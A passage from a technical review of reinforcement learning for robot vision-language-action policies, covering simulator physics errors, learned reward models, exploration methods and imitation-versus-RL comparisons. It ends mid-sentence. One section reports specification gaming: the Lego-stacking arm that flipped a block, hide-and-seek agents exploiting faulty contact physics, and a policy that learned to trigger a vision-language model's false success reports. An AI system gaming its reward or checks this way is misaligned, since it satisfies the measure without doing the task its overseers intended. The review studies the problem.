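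Faulty physics also disrupts RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations. The benchmark skips any starting scene in which its script fails, and on the can-and-basket task, 16 of 22 skipped scenes contained one of these events. The faulty physics therefore affects which scenes the benchmark uses as well as the scores in them.

Most tasks are unaffected. None of LingBot-VA's 40 attempts at moving the can next to the pot contained such an event, and the repair did not change its success rate on 39 tasks outside the affected group. LIBERO runs on a different engine, MuJoCo, which separates overlapping objects more gradually, and only 2 of 400 LIBERO attempts contained such an event. About a third of LIBERO's stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or table, but MuJoCo pushes them out before the robot acts, with almost no effect on scores.

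Zhou, Wu and colleagues studied evaluation, but the same errors would matter more in training. With a single reward of 1 or 0 for the whole attempt, a correctly placed can that the simulator ejects earns 0, and training makes every action in that attempt less likely. Random ejections would mainly slow learning, but these depend on where the can touches the basket's wall, so a policy might learn to avoid harmless contact with baskets, which would not help a real robot.

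The contact model can influence which methods succeed even when it has no outright errors. *Real-IKEA* (2026) describes a simulator with accurate handle shapes and calibrated drawer resistance, and trains a policy in it with PPO. The aim is to test whether such physics leads the policy to use the handle's shape, where cruder physics would let it rely on friction.

### Policies that exploit the check or the physics

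LingBot-VA's lucky bounces were accidents, but reinforcement learning can teach a robot to repeat such accidents, because it makes whatever preceded a reward more likely. Zhou, Wu and colleagues cite two well-known works from 2020 on this problem. One is a DeepMind article on specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. It describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. The arm raised the underside by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. In the other work, Baker and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to use flaws in the contact physics to get rid of ramps that the seekers needed.

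Better checks would have stopped the Lego arm, which exploited a badly chosen reward in correct physics, but not the hiders, which exploited bad physics. Both kinds of exploit are possible in current robot simulators. On RoboLab, another benchmark that uses PhysX, SimuGuard flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts because an object seemed to move along with an open gripper. The researchers looked at 20 of these and found that in 10 the object was sticking to the gripper or passing through it. A policy rewarded only for moving an object could learn to carry it that way, though the models in these attempts had not learned to produce the effect.

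VLAs can also pass a check without attempting the instructed task, even without reinforcement learning. The arm that fetched the salad dressing when given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" would pass a check based only on the bottle's position. Zhou, Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed five simulated test suites and found shortcut solutions.

### Replacing the rule with a learned model

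A written rule needs a simulator that stores the objects' positions, and it gives no credit for partial progress. Several projects therefore use a neural network to score attempts from images. This avoids writing a rule for each task, but the network may misread the scene.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using only rewards from a general vision-language model, which estimated from the images and the instruction whether the robot was succeeding. On a nut-fitting task, the reward rose steadily during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the scenes that triggered those false reports, whereas in a test each false report would only have distorted one score.

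*VLA-RFT* replaces both the check and the physics. For this method, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, trained a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current one and the robot's actions. They trained it on LIBERO recordings and then used it in place of the simulator:

1. The policy receives a recorded image and proposes several different action chunks.
2. The world model predicts a short video for each chunk.
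3. It also predicts a video for the actions that the demonstrator took from the same image.
4. Each chunk's reward is higher the more closely its video resembles the demonstrator's, in its pixels and in a learned measure of visual similarity.
5. Training makes chunks with above-average rewards more likely, as in GRPO.

The third step uses predicted images of the demonstration instead of the real ones in the recording, because the world model's predictions are slightly blurred or wrong. Comparing predicted images with real ones would penalise the policy for the world model's mistakes. When both videos come from the same model, many of these mistakes cancel. Comparing two predicted videos raised average success on LIBERO from 86.6% to 91.1% in 400 training steps, while rewarding similarity between the actions themselves, with no world model, raised it by only 1.1 points.

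Li, Ding and colleagues also moved objects or the gripper from their usual starting positions and report that their method makes the policy more robust. They tested two sizes of disturbance, and the table gives success rates for the larger one.

| Success (%) | Before, standard | Before, disturbed | After, standard | After, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite, object moved up to 5 cm | 88.0 | 48.0 | 94.4 | 52.5 |
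| Goal suite, target moved up to 5 cm | 92.8 | 44.8 | 95.4 | 51.5 |
| Spatial suite, gripper start changed | 88.4 | 63.5 | 94.4 | 67.0 |
| Long suite, all three changes | 77.2 | 34.0 | 80.2 | 37.0 |

Success under disturbance rose by 3.0 to 6.7 points, but success on the standard tasks rose by similar amounts. The drop caused by a disturbance shrank only on the Goal suite, from 48 to 44 points. On the Long suite it stayed at 43, and on the other two it grew slightly. The policy became more reliable in general, including in disturbed scenes, but not much less sensitive to disturbance.

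That is roughly what one would expect from the reward in *VLA-RFT*, which measures resemblance to a demonstration, not task success. Although the method uses reinforcement learning, its objective is still close to imitation. If the demonstrator grasped a can, pushing it earns less than grasping it, even if both would work. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this reward limits the policy's ability to find strategies better than the expert's.

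A world model can also predict impossible events, and a policy can learn to rely on them just as it can rely on a flaw in PhysX. Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) propose a related design in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*. To guard against this risk, they would keep the predicted sequences short and the policy close to its starting point. These precautions also limit how far the policy can move beyond its demonstrations. The reward increases as the network's internal description of the scene gets closer to its description of a picture of the goal. They warn that this distance may not shrink steadily on the way to success. For instance, if an arm has to back away from a block before grasping it from the other side, this reward could penalise a necessary step.

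### Estimating the chance of success

Other learned rewards estimate progress. Developers usually train these models on successful demonstrations and use elapsed time as the label, so an image halfway through a recording counts as 50% complete. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* that this method is unreliable for reinforcement learning, where many attempts fail. For example, a gripper above the bowl near the end of a demonstration means the task is almost done, but in a failed attempt the gripper may arrive there empty.

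Their model, eVTA₀, instead estimates the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and the most recent images. It learns from the policy's own successes and failures. For the last moment of an attempt, the training target is the actual outcome, 1 or 0 in the basic version. For every earlier moment, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives one step later:

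$$y_t=\begin{cases}\text{outcome} & \text{at the last step}\\ \hat p_{t+1} & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Over many updates, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier moments in the attempt. If attempts usually fail after the bowl slips in the gripper, the estimated chance of success at the moment of the slip gradually falls, even though nobody labelled slipping as bad. Wu and colleagues prove that in the ideal case this procedure recovers the true probabilities.

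If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discount, PPO's critic also estimates the probability of success, because that probability equals the expected future reward. Unlike the critic, eVTA₀ is a separate model meant to work across many tasks, and its estimates serve as the reward.

Using the probability itself as the reward at every step would recreate the problem with the cube, because a robot that hovered at 60% would collect 0.6 per step for as long as it stayed there. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract 1, so the robot loses 0.4 per step instead. On LIBERO, this reward improved success rates by 5.4 to 13.8% over the starting policy and had the best average of the reward models they compared under the same training budget.

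The estimates are only reliable for the kind of behaviour in the training data, and reinforcement learning keeps changing how the robot behaves. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain eVTA₀ on new attempts as the policy improves. In their tests on real robots under unfamiliar conditions, retraining gave success rates 15 to 20% higher than keeping eVTA₀ fixed.

However, retraining cannot correct a wrong outcome label, and in a simulator the labels still come from a success check. If a can bounced out of a basket and landed back inside, the check would label the attempt a success, and eVTA₀ would learn to score the moments before the bounce higher.

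## How exploration finds successes, and when it finds none

Reinforcement learning has no recording of a better movement to copy, so a new behaviour must first occur by chance in the policy's own attempts before a success check can reward it. During training, SimpleVLA-RL, by Li and colleagues, draws each action token at random according to the model's probabilities, so eight attempts from the same scene differ somewhat. In tests, it always takes the most probable token. The training updates reinforce whatever worked, and no part of the procedure specifically searches for new behaviour.

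### Ten unusual steps in a row

A token policy gives every bin some probability, which seems to put every movement within reach. But a single unusual action rarely changes the outcome of a task. Suppose a policy has learned to grasp a can, and at each step there is a 10% chance that it pushes the can instead. If the can reaches the pot only after ten pushing steps in a row, and the draws are independent, the chance of this happening is

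$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. A training run of 256,000 attempts, like the π0 run described earlier, would have about a 1 in 39,000 chance of containing even one such attempt.

Independent random draws also tend to cancel out, so the arm wobbles around its usual path instead of taking a different one. If noise moves the gripper 1 millimetre to the left or right at each of 100 steps, the typical total shift is about 10 millimetres, not 100. The policy may correct part of that shift when new images arrive.

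Repeated updates can still produce the new behaviour if easier scenes reward part of it. In some training scenes, the can may start so close to the pot that two pushing steps are enough. With a 10% chance per step, that happens in one attempt in 100, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose the updates raise the chance of a pushing step to 50%, and this carries over to scenes where the can is further away. Ten pushing steps in a row then occur in about one attempt in 1,000, and at 80% per step, in about one in nine. The first policy would practically never have pushed a can that far, but a later one does so regularly, though each update was small. This may be how Li and colleagues' policy came to push a can that its demonstrators had always grasped.

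The process needs a series of intermediate behaviours that each earn a reward. If every can starts far from the pot, two pushing steps earn nothing, so training doesn't lead early versions of the policy to push more. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 also does little to favour pushing once grasping works almost every time, because a successful push earns no more than a successful grasp.

### Three changes that widen the search

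Li and colleagues observed that VLAs tend to settle on a narrow range of solutions because their training demonstrations are so similar. They made three changes to GRPO to counter this and compared training with and without each change on LIBERO's Long tasks.

Discarding groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail raised the success rate by about 15 points, although it does not make the attempts more varied. The comparison probably overstates the benefit because it is based on the number of training steps, and a step needs more simulated attempts when discarded groups have to be replaced.

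Raising the upper clip limit added about 10 points. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, one round of updates can raise an action's probability from 1% to about 1.2%. Li and colleagues widened the range to 0.8 to 1.28, which allows a rise to 1.28%. The difference compounds, so getting from 1% to 50% takes about 22 rounds with the lower limit and 16 with the higher one. The change mostly helps rare actions, because an action already at 90% has little room to rise.

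They also raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, for a gain of about 15 points. If $f_i$ is the network's score for bin $i$, the probability of drawing that bin at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose that at $T=1$ one bin has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each. At $T=1.6$, the first bin falls to 62% and each of the others rises to 3.8%. More attempts will fail as a result, as they did when Chen and colleagues added noise to π0, but the attempts that succeed are more likely to contain something unusual.

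The gains from the three changes may not be additive, since each comparison varies only one change. But combined with GRPO, the changes can make up for a severe shortage of demonstrations. After fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48.9% of LIBERO attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. Fine-tuning on all 50 demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning, gave an average of 91.0%. On the Long tasks, reinforcement learning raised the one-demonstration model's success rate from 17.3% to 91.7%.

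### When no attempt succeeds

One demonstration per task was enough for reinforcement learning to work on LIBERO, but without any, the same model scored 0%, and Li and colleagues considered it incapable of learning this way. To examine this limit more closely, they compared three versions of OpenVLA-OFT on each of five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks: one with no fine-tuning on the task, one fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations of it and one fine-tuned on 1,000. Each version practised in 1,000 randomised scenes and was then tested in 100 others.

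| Success before → after reinforcement learning (%) | No demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can next to a pot | 0 → 0 | 9.4 → 51.6 | 28.1 → 61.2 |
| Place one object to the left of another | 0 → 0 | 7.8 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 45.3 |
| Place one object to the right of another | 0 → 0 | 7.8 → 27.2 | 28.7 → 37.5 |
| Place a phone on a stand | 0 → 0 | 10.1 → 18.8 | 17.1 → 39.6 |
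| Pick up two bottles | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 4.3 | 29.7 → 68.3 |
| Average | 0 → 0 | 7.3 → 25.4 | 28.2 → 50.4 |

Without demonstrations, the model did nothing relevant to the tasks, so it never earned a reward to learn from. This is probably partly because the tasks use two arms, while OpenVLA's original seven-number actions control only one. A model pretrained on two-armed robots might have had some successes from the start.

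The bottle task shows how slow learning becomes just above zero. If each attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.012)^8\approx 9\%$$

so training discards about ten groups in every eleven. Filling a batch with 64 usable groups would take about 5,600 attempts. At a success rate of 28%, it would take about 550. These are only rough figures, because the success rates in the table come from greedy evaluation, which always takes the most probable token, whereas training samples at a temperature of 1.6. The success rate during training may have been higher or lower.

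Li and colleagues conclude that a policy below some threshold of ability is too weak to improve much through reinforcement learning. The result for a starting success rate of exactly zero is clear, but the evidence for a threshold above zero rests mainly on the bottle task. On three of the five tasks, the model with 100 demonstrations gained more points than the one with 1,000. The starting success rate is also a poor predictor of the gain. With 100 demonstrations, the phone task started slightly higher than the can task but gained 9 points, compared with 42 for the can task. How the successes come about probably matters too, since a policy that succeeds by chance in a few easy scenes may improve less than one that nearly succeeds everywhere.

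Practice also did not fully replace the missing demonstrations. On average, 100 demonstrations plus reinforcement learning gave 25.4%, slightly less than 1,000 demonstrations alone. Several groups have therefore looked for other ways to get the first successes.

### Keeping rare actions in the base policy

One approach is to change the imitation stage so that the base policy tries a wider range of actions when it explores. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions in some situation, and the demonstrator took the same action in both recordings of it. Cloning gives that action a probability of 100% and the other nine 0%, although two recordings are weak evidence of what the demonstrator would do a third time.

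Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that cloning a policy from too few demonstrations can make later practice useless. In the tasks they construct, there is then at least a 50% chance that the policy never takes an action it needs to match the demonstrator, so practice cannot reveal that the action works. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect.

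Adding random actions everywhere would fix this, but it also spoils situations in which the demonstrations make the right action clear. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that noise weak enough to preserve cloning's performance can make the missing actions extremely rare. They therefore add randomness mainly where the demonstrations are thin. In the simplest case, if $n$ recordings cover a situation, $n_a$ of them show action $a$, and there are $A$ possible actions, they use the probability

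$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+A}$$

This is the best estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour for someone who began by considering all behaviours equally likely. In the example with two recordings, the demonstrated action gets a probability of 3/12, or 25%, and each of the other nine gets about 8%. With 200 identical recordings, the demonstrated action gets 96% and each of the others about 0.5%. The final policy mixes a small share of these probabilities into the cloned ones, which provably preserves cloning's performance guarantee.

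Robot actions are continuous and no two camera images are the same, so counting does not work in practice. Instead, the researchers train many small networks on different random resamplings of the demonstrations. The networks disagree about the right action where the data are thin. The researchers add more noise to the demonstrated actions where the disagreement is larger, then train the policy on them.

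The tests used diffusion policies on 16 LIBERO tasks. Before any practice, the success rate was 23.5% with the new method and 22.2% with ordinary cloning. Each policy then made 2,000 attempts at a task, from which a critic learned to estimate the value of actions. In the final test, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimate. Success rose to 63.4% with the new method, 47.6% with uniform noise and 36.3% with ordinary cloning. On a real arm, with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 practice attempts, the new method succeeded in 13 of 20 tests and cloning in 5.

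These gains seem to come from giving the critic a wider choice of actions rather than from better exploration, at least in the one case where Wagenmaker and colleagues could check. On a simulated lifting task, they used one policy to collect the practice attempts and another to propose actions in the test. Collecting with the cloned policy and proposing with the new one gave 82.7% success, about as good as using the new policy for both, so the critic learned enough from ordinary attempts. The reverse combination gave only 29.4%. This comparison cannot separate the two effects when the algorithm retrains the policy itself. In that setting, the new method reached 75% success on a harder task with about half as much practice.

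The method is also designed to add little randomness where demonstrations are plentiful and agree. If 1,000 recordings all show someone grasping a can, the policy becomes almost certain to grasp it. The method can therefore recover actions the demonstrator might have taken, but is unlikely to produce an approach the demonstrator consistently avoided.

### Changing the instruction

Noise changes a movement a little at a time, but a different instruction can change every action in an attempt. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find first successes. In its main example, a π0.5 model fine-tuned on a limited number of LIBERO demonstrations is told to "close the microwave", but the arm picks up a mug and stalls. This is probably because one of the training tasks was to put a similar mug in the microwave and close it. When the instruction is "push on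 the microwave door until it shuts", the same model pushes the door and sometimes closes it.

The search for such wordings works as follows:

1. The policy attempts the task with the original instruction, while its weights stay fixed.
2. A vision-language model looks at images from the attempts, summarises what went wrong and proposes five new wordings.
3. The policy attempts the task ten times with each wording. Any wording that leads to a success goes into a pool.
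4. After ten rounds of this, PPO trains the policy on attempts with both the original instruction and the wordings in the pool. The share with the original instruction grows as the policy gets better at following it.

The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the original task, so a wording can be inaccurate or ungrammatical as long as it leads to success. But the robot will later receive the original instruction, so each update adjusts the probability of an action under both wordings at once. A policy that practised only with the single best wording succeeded in 65% of training attempts but in only 40% of tests with the original instruction. The full method succeeded in 64% of those tests.

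Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO-PRO. On the hardest tasks, new wordings raised the frozen π0.5 model's success rate from 1.3% to 6.4%, which is still low but gives PPO more successes to reinforce. On one task with a changed goal, ordinary PPO was still at 0% after 120 training steps, while the new method had gone from 4.3% to 77.7%. The search took 60,000 simulated steps for a set of ten tasks, compared with 15 million for PPO. On one set of ten tasks, random paraphrases gave the frozen model an average success rate of 6.8%, compared with 29.2% for the wordings from the search, and they never worked on nine of the tasks.

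The researchers also trained directly on a real arm, with 128 practice attempts per task. Average success on three tasks rose from 15% to 45%, compared with 20% for ordinary PPO. These averages come from only 20 test attempts per task, and the model had already learned all three tasks from demonstrations.

Their results for individual tasks include exceptions to the finding that reinforcement learning cannot start from a success rate of zero. A GR00T model had a measured success rate of 0% on 49 LIBERO-PRO tasks, yet ordinary PPO reached at least 36% on eight of them. One likely reason is that the model had a small chance of success that the measurement missed, since the lowest non-zero rates in these results are about 2%. Another is that each policy practised a set of tasks together, so what it learned on one could help with another, whereas Li and colleagues trained each RoboTwin task separately.

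Varying the instruction raised the number of these tasks with substantial success from 8 to only 11. On two tasks where ordinary PPO reached 92% and 56%, the new method ended at 0%. Thirty-five of the 49 tasks stayed at 0% success with both methods. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a new wording can only bring out abilities the model already has.

### Letting a planner lead the way

A task with several stages may need more than one new instruction. *EXIMO* (Sukhija, Groth and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that keeps giving new instructions during the attempt. The planner is Google's Gemini, a general vision-language model, and a three-billion-parameter VLA from Google DeepMind carries out its instructions. If the task is to put a plate and a bowl on a rack, Gemini might first use an image of the scene to instruct the VLA to pick up the blue plate with the left hand. It then gives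 the next instruction based on new images.

The researchers then fine-tune the VLA on the attempts that pass the simulator's success check. They replace Gemini's step-by-step instructions with the original goal, so the VLA learns to do the whole task without a planner. Finally, they train a small network by reinforcement learning to correct the VLA's actions.

The tests covered 22 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, with 1,000 attempts per task. Some tasks combined several familiar actions, while others described the object indirectly, as in "put the item that a monkey can eat into the bowl". The planner raised the success rate, and the fine-tuned VLA then did better without the planner than the original VLA had done with it. Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned VLA further. Reinforcement learning on the original VLA never matched those results, even with more simulated steps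 to compensate for the planner's attempts.

The fine-tuning stage was essential. In another experiment, Sukhija and colleagues skipped it and let the planner guide some of the attempts during reinforcement learning. The robot succeeded more often during training, but in tests without the planner it did worse than a robot trained without it. The researchers suggest that the small network had learned to correct the actions the VLA takes when it follows Gemini's instructions, which differ from those it takes when given only the goal. Jiang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained with only the best wording. In both experiments, the policy found successes under conditions that it would not have later.

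### Starting near the goal

In a simulator, an attempt can also start when the task is almost done. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) resets the simulator to a state near the end of a recorded demonstration, for example with a peg already at the edge of its hole. Even random actions have a fair chance of success from there. Each time the policy succeeds reliably, the starting point moves a few steps back along the recording, until the policy can do the whole task from the demonstration's first state. Training then spreads to other starting states, favoring those similar to the demonstrated one and those from which the policy succeeds only some of the time.

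This removes the problem of the ten unusual steps, because the policy has to discover only one new action at a time. If each correct action has a 10% chance at first, an attempt that starts one step from the goal succeeds 10% of the time. If training raises the chance of that last action to 90%, an attempt that starts two steps away succeeds 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). If every later stage goes the same way, the tenth stage begins with a success rate of about 4%, compared with one in ten billion without the earlier stages.

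With one demonstration per task and a reward only for success, the method reached an average success rate close to 100% on 14 ManiSkill tasks within an hour. The tasks included inserting a peg, pushing a T-shaped block into place and having a humanoid robot put an apple in a bowl. The method worked almost as well without the demonstrator's actions, using only the sequence of states, so a person could record the demonstration with a different way of controlling the robot.

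The policies were small networks trained from scratch, not VLAs, and the method may not be easy to apply to a VLA. The method worked with two algorithms that store and reuse past attempts, but failed completely with PPO, which most VLA projects use. It also needs a simulator that can start from any state. On a real robot, someone would have to put the peg at the edge of the hole by hand before each attempt.

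### Guidance that switches off

Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, reverse the usual roles. Instead of improving a VLA, they use one to guide a separate, smaller policy that learns with PPO. The small policy receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator and can react faster than a VLA. During at most 20% of the steps in an attempt, the VLA suggests a movement, but the robot never carries it out. Training merely adds a penalty when the small policy moves in a different direction:

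$$\ell = 1-\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two movements. If the VLA suggests 10 millimetres to the left and the policy moves 2 millimetres to the left, there is no penalty. A movement at right angles costs 1, and one in the opposite direction costs 2. The policy thus gets a rough idea of where to go but works out the distances for itself. As its rewards increase, the program consults the VLA less often, and after a clear improvement it switches the guidance off for good. Otherwise a mediocre VLA could hold back a policy that had become better than it.

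The researchers compared methods on nine variants of ManiSkill tasks, most with simplified rewards. After a fixed number of steps for each task, average success was 78.1% with guidance and 34.2% with PPO alone. A version that penalised the full distance from the VLA's suggestion reached only 35.3%, so using only the direction seems to account for most of the benefit. On the harder of two pick-and-place variants, PPO stayed at 0% while the guided policy averaged 65.9%, but the guided policy's six training runs varied widely, with a confidence interval from 0 to 100%. On two of the easier variants, PPO alone did slightly better.

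Moroncelli and colleagues found that even VLAs that succeeded in only 10% of their own attempts made learning faster. A VLA that usually fails to grasp the cube can still guide exploration roughly towards it.

### What still comes from demonstrations

All five methods depend on demonstrations somewhere, though not always on demonstrations of the new task.

| Method | Demonstrations of the task itself | Demonstrations used elsewhere |
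|---|---|---|
| Posterior behavioural cloning | Normally yes, ten in the corn test | Other tasks, when one policy learns several |
| Varied instructions | None for the changed LIBERO tasks | Fine-tuning and pretraining of the VLA |
| Planner (EXIMO) | None | Remote-controlled recordings that taught the VLA basic skills |
| Starting near the goal (FlashRFCL) | One, and the states alone are enough | None |
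| Guidance from a VLA | None for the policy that learns | Training of the VLA, which usually included the same tasks |

The planner and the varied instructions need no demonstrations of the new task because they draw on movements the VLA has already learned. When Sukhija and colleagues restricted Gemini to "pick" and "put" commands on five tasks, the robot did about as well as with free instructions. That suggests these tasks required familiar movements in a new order or with a new object. Neither method would be likely to produce a first success at unscrewing a lid if nothing in the VLA's training involved twisting.

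For such a task, the easiest solution may be to train a policy using one demonstration and a simulator that can start near the demonstration's end. That policy could perform the task many times in simulation to provide demonstrations for a VLA, although Choi and colleagues did not test this.

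## Reinforcement learning and imitation compared on unfamiliar scenes

Practice in a simulator makes a robot better at the tasks it practises, but it may not help the robot cope when the scene changes. To test this directly, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then tested both under the same changes. They used a single task in ManiSkill, in which a simulated arm puts an object on a plate.

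### One task under 15 changes

Each training scene contained one of 16 objects, one of 16 table surfaces and a yellow plate. The positions of the object and the plate varied within a rectangle on the table, while the arm always started in the same pose. The demonstrations for the imitation copy came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues trained on sets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations. Success levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations, both in training scenes and with unseen objects and tables, so they used the model trained on that set for the comparison.

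The other copy was trained on only the 140 warm-up demonstrations and then practised with PPO. After about 400,000 simulated steps it overtook the imitation model on unseen objects and tables, and by the end it performed 42.6% better on them. This must be a relative figure, since the success rates for unseen objects alone differ by 26 percentage points. The table lists ten of the 15 changes covered in the detailed results.

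| Success (%) | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 78.1 | 93.8 | 15.7 |
| Unseen tables | 71.9 | 84.4 | 12.5 |
| Strong texture laid over the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 7.3 |
| Strong texture laid over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 16.2 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| Unseen containers | 61.5 | 75.0 | 13.5 |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 | 21.9 |
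| Two unseen objects, instruction names one | 29.7 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Object and plate outside the training area | 56.8 | 80.7 | 23.9 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 45.8 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 | 45.9 |

Liu and colleagues describe the two copies as comparable in the training scenes, but in their detailed results, reinforcement learning leads by almost 16 points there. A 12-point lead on unseen tables is therefore no sign of extra robustness. Across the five visual tests, the lead also averages 12 points. Both copies trained with the same 16 tables, and the researchers suspect that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those it trained on.

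Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation is clearly larger on unseen objects than in training scenes, but not on unseen containers. The largest leads, 46 points each, come from changing the arm's starting pose and from moving the object at the fifth step of an attempt. Neither situation occurs in the planner's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning did not deliberately include them either, but a policy that misses a grasp or knocks an object aside during training has to continue from a similar situation. Recordings of the attempts fit this explanation: after a failed grasp, the reinforcement learning policy went back for the object, while the imitation policy carried on as if the grasp had succeeded.

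Much of the difference in success rate arises after the grasp. With unseen objects, the imitation policy grasped and kept hold of the object in 72% of attempts, compared with 83% for the reinforcement learning policy. If every success included a steady hold, 63% of the imitation policy's holds led to success, compared with 86% for the reinforcement learning policy. In one recording, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding and never went on to the next step.

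The planner may have contributed to this stalling. Its recordings contained many steps in which the arm barely moved, and models trained on them often froze. Liu and colleagues deleted about a third of the recorded actions, which greatly reduced the problem but may not have eliminated it. They also acknowledge that human demonstrations would have been more varied than the planner's. Imitation might have performed better with human data.

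### A stronger imitation baseline

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov repeated both kinds of training on the same benchmark. Imitation training on 2,000 planner demonstrations for 7,500 steps produced a better model than training on 16,000 demonstrations for 60,000 steps. The table's group averages for the original study come from that study's detailed results.

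| Success (%) | Training scenes | Visual changes | Objects, containers, wording | Positions and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Liu and colleagues | 78 | 64 | 54 | 40 |
| Imitation, Poyarkov and colleagues | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 |
| PPO, Liu and colleagues | 94 | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| PPO, Poyarkov and colleagues | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 |

Better-tuned imitation reduces reinforcement learning's lead on visual changes from 12 points to 2, but on positions and disturbances only from 39 points to 36. An imitation model that had probably trained for too long therefore explains some of the published lead, but not the largest part of it.

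The rerun also casts doubt on the levelling-off at 16,000 demonstrations. If 2,000 demonstrations with early stopping beat 16,000 without it, the original curve partly reflects how long the models trained, not only how much they could learn from the demonstrations. With a better training recipe, the success rate might level off at a higher value or at a different number of demonstrations.

The main question for Poyarkov and colleagues was whether demonstrations could make reinforcement learning cheaper. They tried three ways of using them:

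- PPO starts from the finished imitation model instead of the model with the 140-demonstration warm-up.
- PPO starts from the warm-up model, and each update also includes some behaviour cloning on the 2,000 demonstrations.
- PPO starts from the warm-up model, with a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of the frozen imitation model. The penalty applies in the situations that the practising policy reaches.

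In the last two versions, the extra term keeps its full weight for the first 100,000 simulated steps, then fades to zero by step 300,000, after which training uses only the reward.

| Success (%) | Training scenes | Visual changes | Objects, containers, wording | Positions and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone, 1 million steps | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO from the imitation model, 1 million steps | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 |
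| PPO with cloning, 1 million steps | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| PPO with the penalty, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 |
| PPO alone, 2 million steps | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 |

With the penalty, PPO needed about half as many simulated steps to reach the same level. More surprisingly, after a million steps, PPO started from the imitation model succeeded in 51% of attempts with changed positions and disturbances, only 5 points more than the imitation model itself and 16 points less than PPO alone. As Poyarkov and colleagues suggest, fitting the demonstrations closely seems to have made the policy's movements harder to change. This may be because a policy that assigns high probability to the planner's movements rarely tries others. If so, thorough imitation can delay the kind of improvement that reinforcement learning is best at.

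Differences of a few points in these tables mean little, because most of the results come from two training runs and some from one. When the penalty had a sixth of its usual weight, average success on the changed scenes was 52%, compared with 64% for PPO without any penalty. Such a mild penalty is unlikely to lower success by 12 points, so chance may account for ten points or more. The original study averages over three random seeds, but these may be three rounds of testing rather than three training runs, since the rerun applies the benchmark's protocol that way. The gap on positions and disturbances is too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation, and it appeared both times.

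### One demonstration per task, and one task held out

On LIBERO, Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations that OpenVLA-OFT had before reinforcement learning, and the gains differ by suite.

| Success (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration per task | 63.6 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 17.3 |
| 1 demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 91.7 |
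| 50 demonstrations per task | 91.6 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 86.5 |
| 50 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the other 49 demonstrations add only about two points on average, and nearly seven on the Long tasks. Reinforcement learning raises the one-demonstration model's average from 48.9% to 96.9%, but this gain does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the model also trains on more starting arrangements. One demonstration shows one arrangement per task, while reinforcement learning used 500 for each set of ten tasks, at least in the 50-demonstration experiment. A fairer comparison is between one demonstration plus reinforcement learning (96.9%) and 50 demonstrations alone (91.0%), because both policies have probably trained on about 50 arrangements per task. Reinforcement learning then has an advantage of about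 six points. Standard LIBERO tests shift the objects only slightly, so most of this advantage is higher reliability on familiar scenes.

A second experiment tested tasks that the robot had not practised. Li and colleagues set aside one task from a suite of ten and trained on the other nine, either by cloning all 450 of their demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. They did this for three different tasks in each of the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. Both methods reached over 90% on the nine training tasks, but the results on the held-out tasks were very different:

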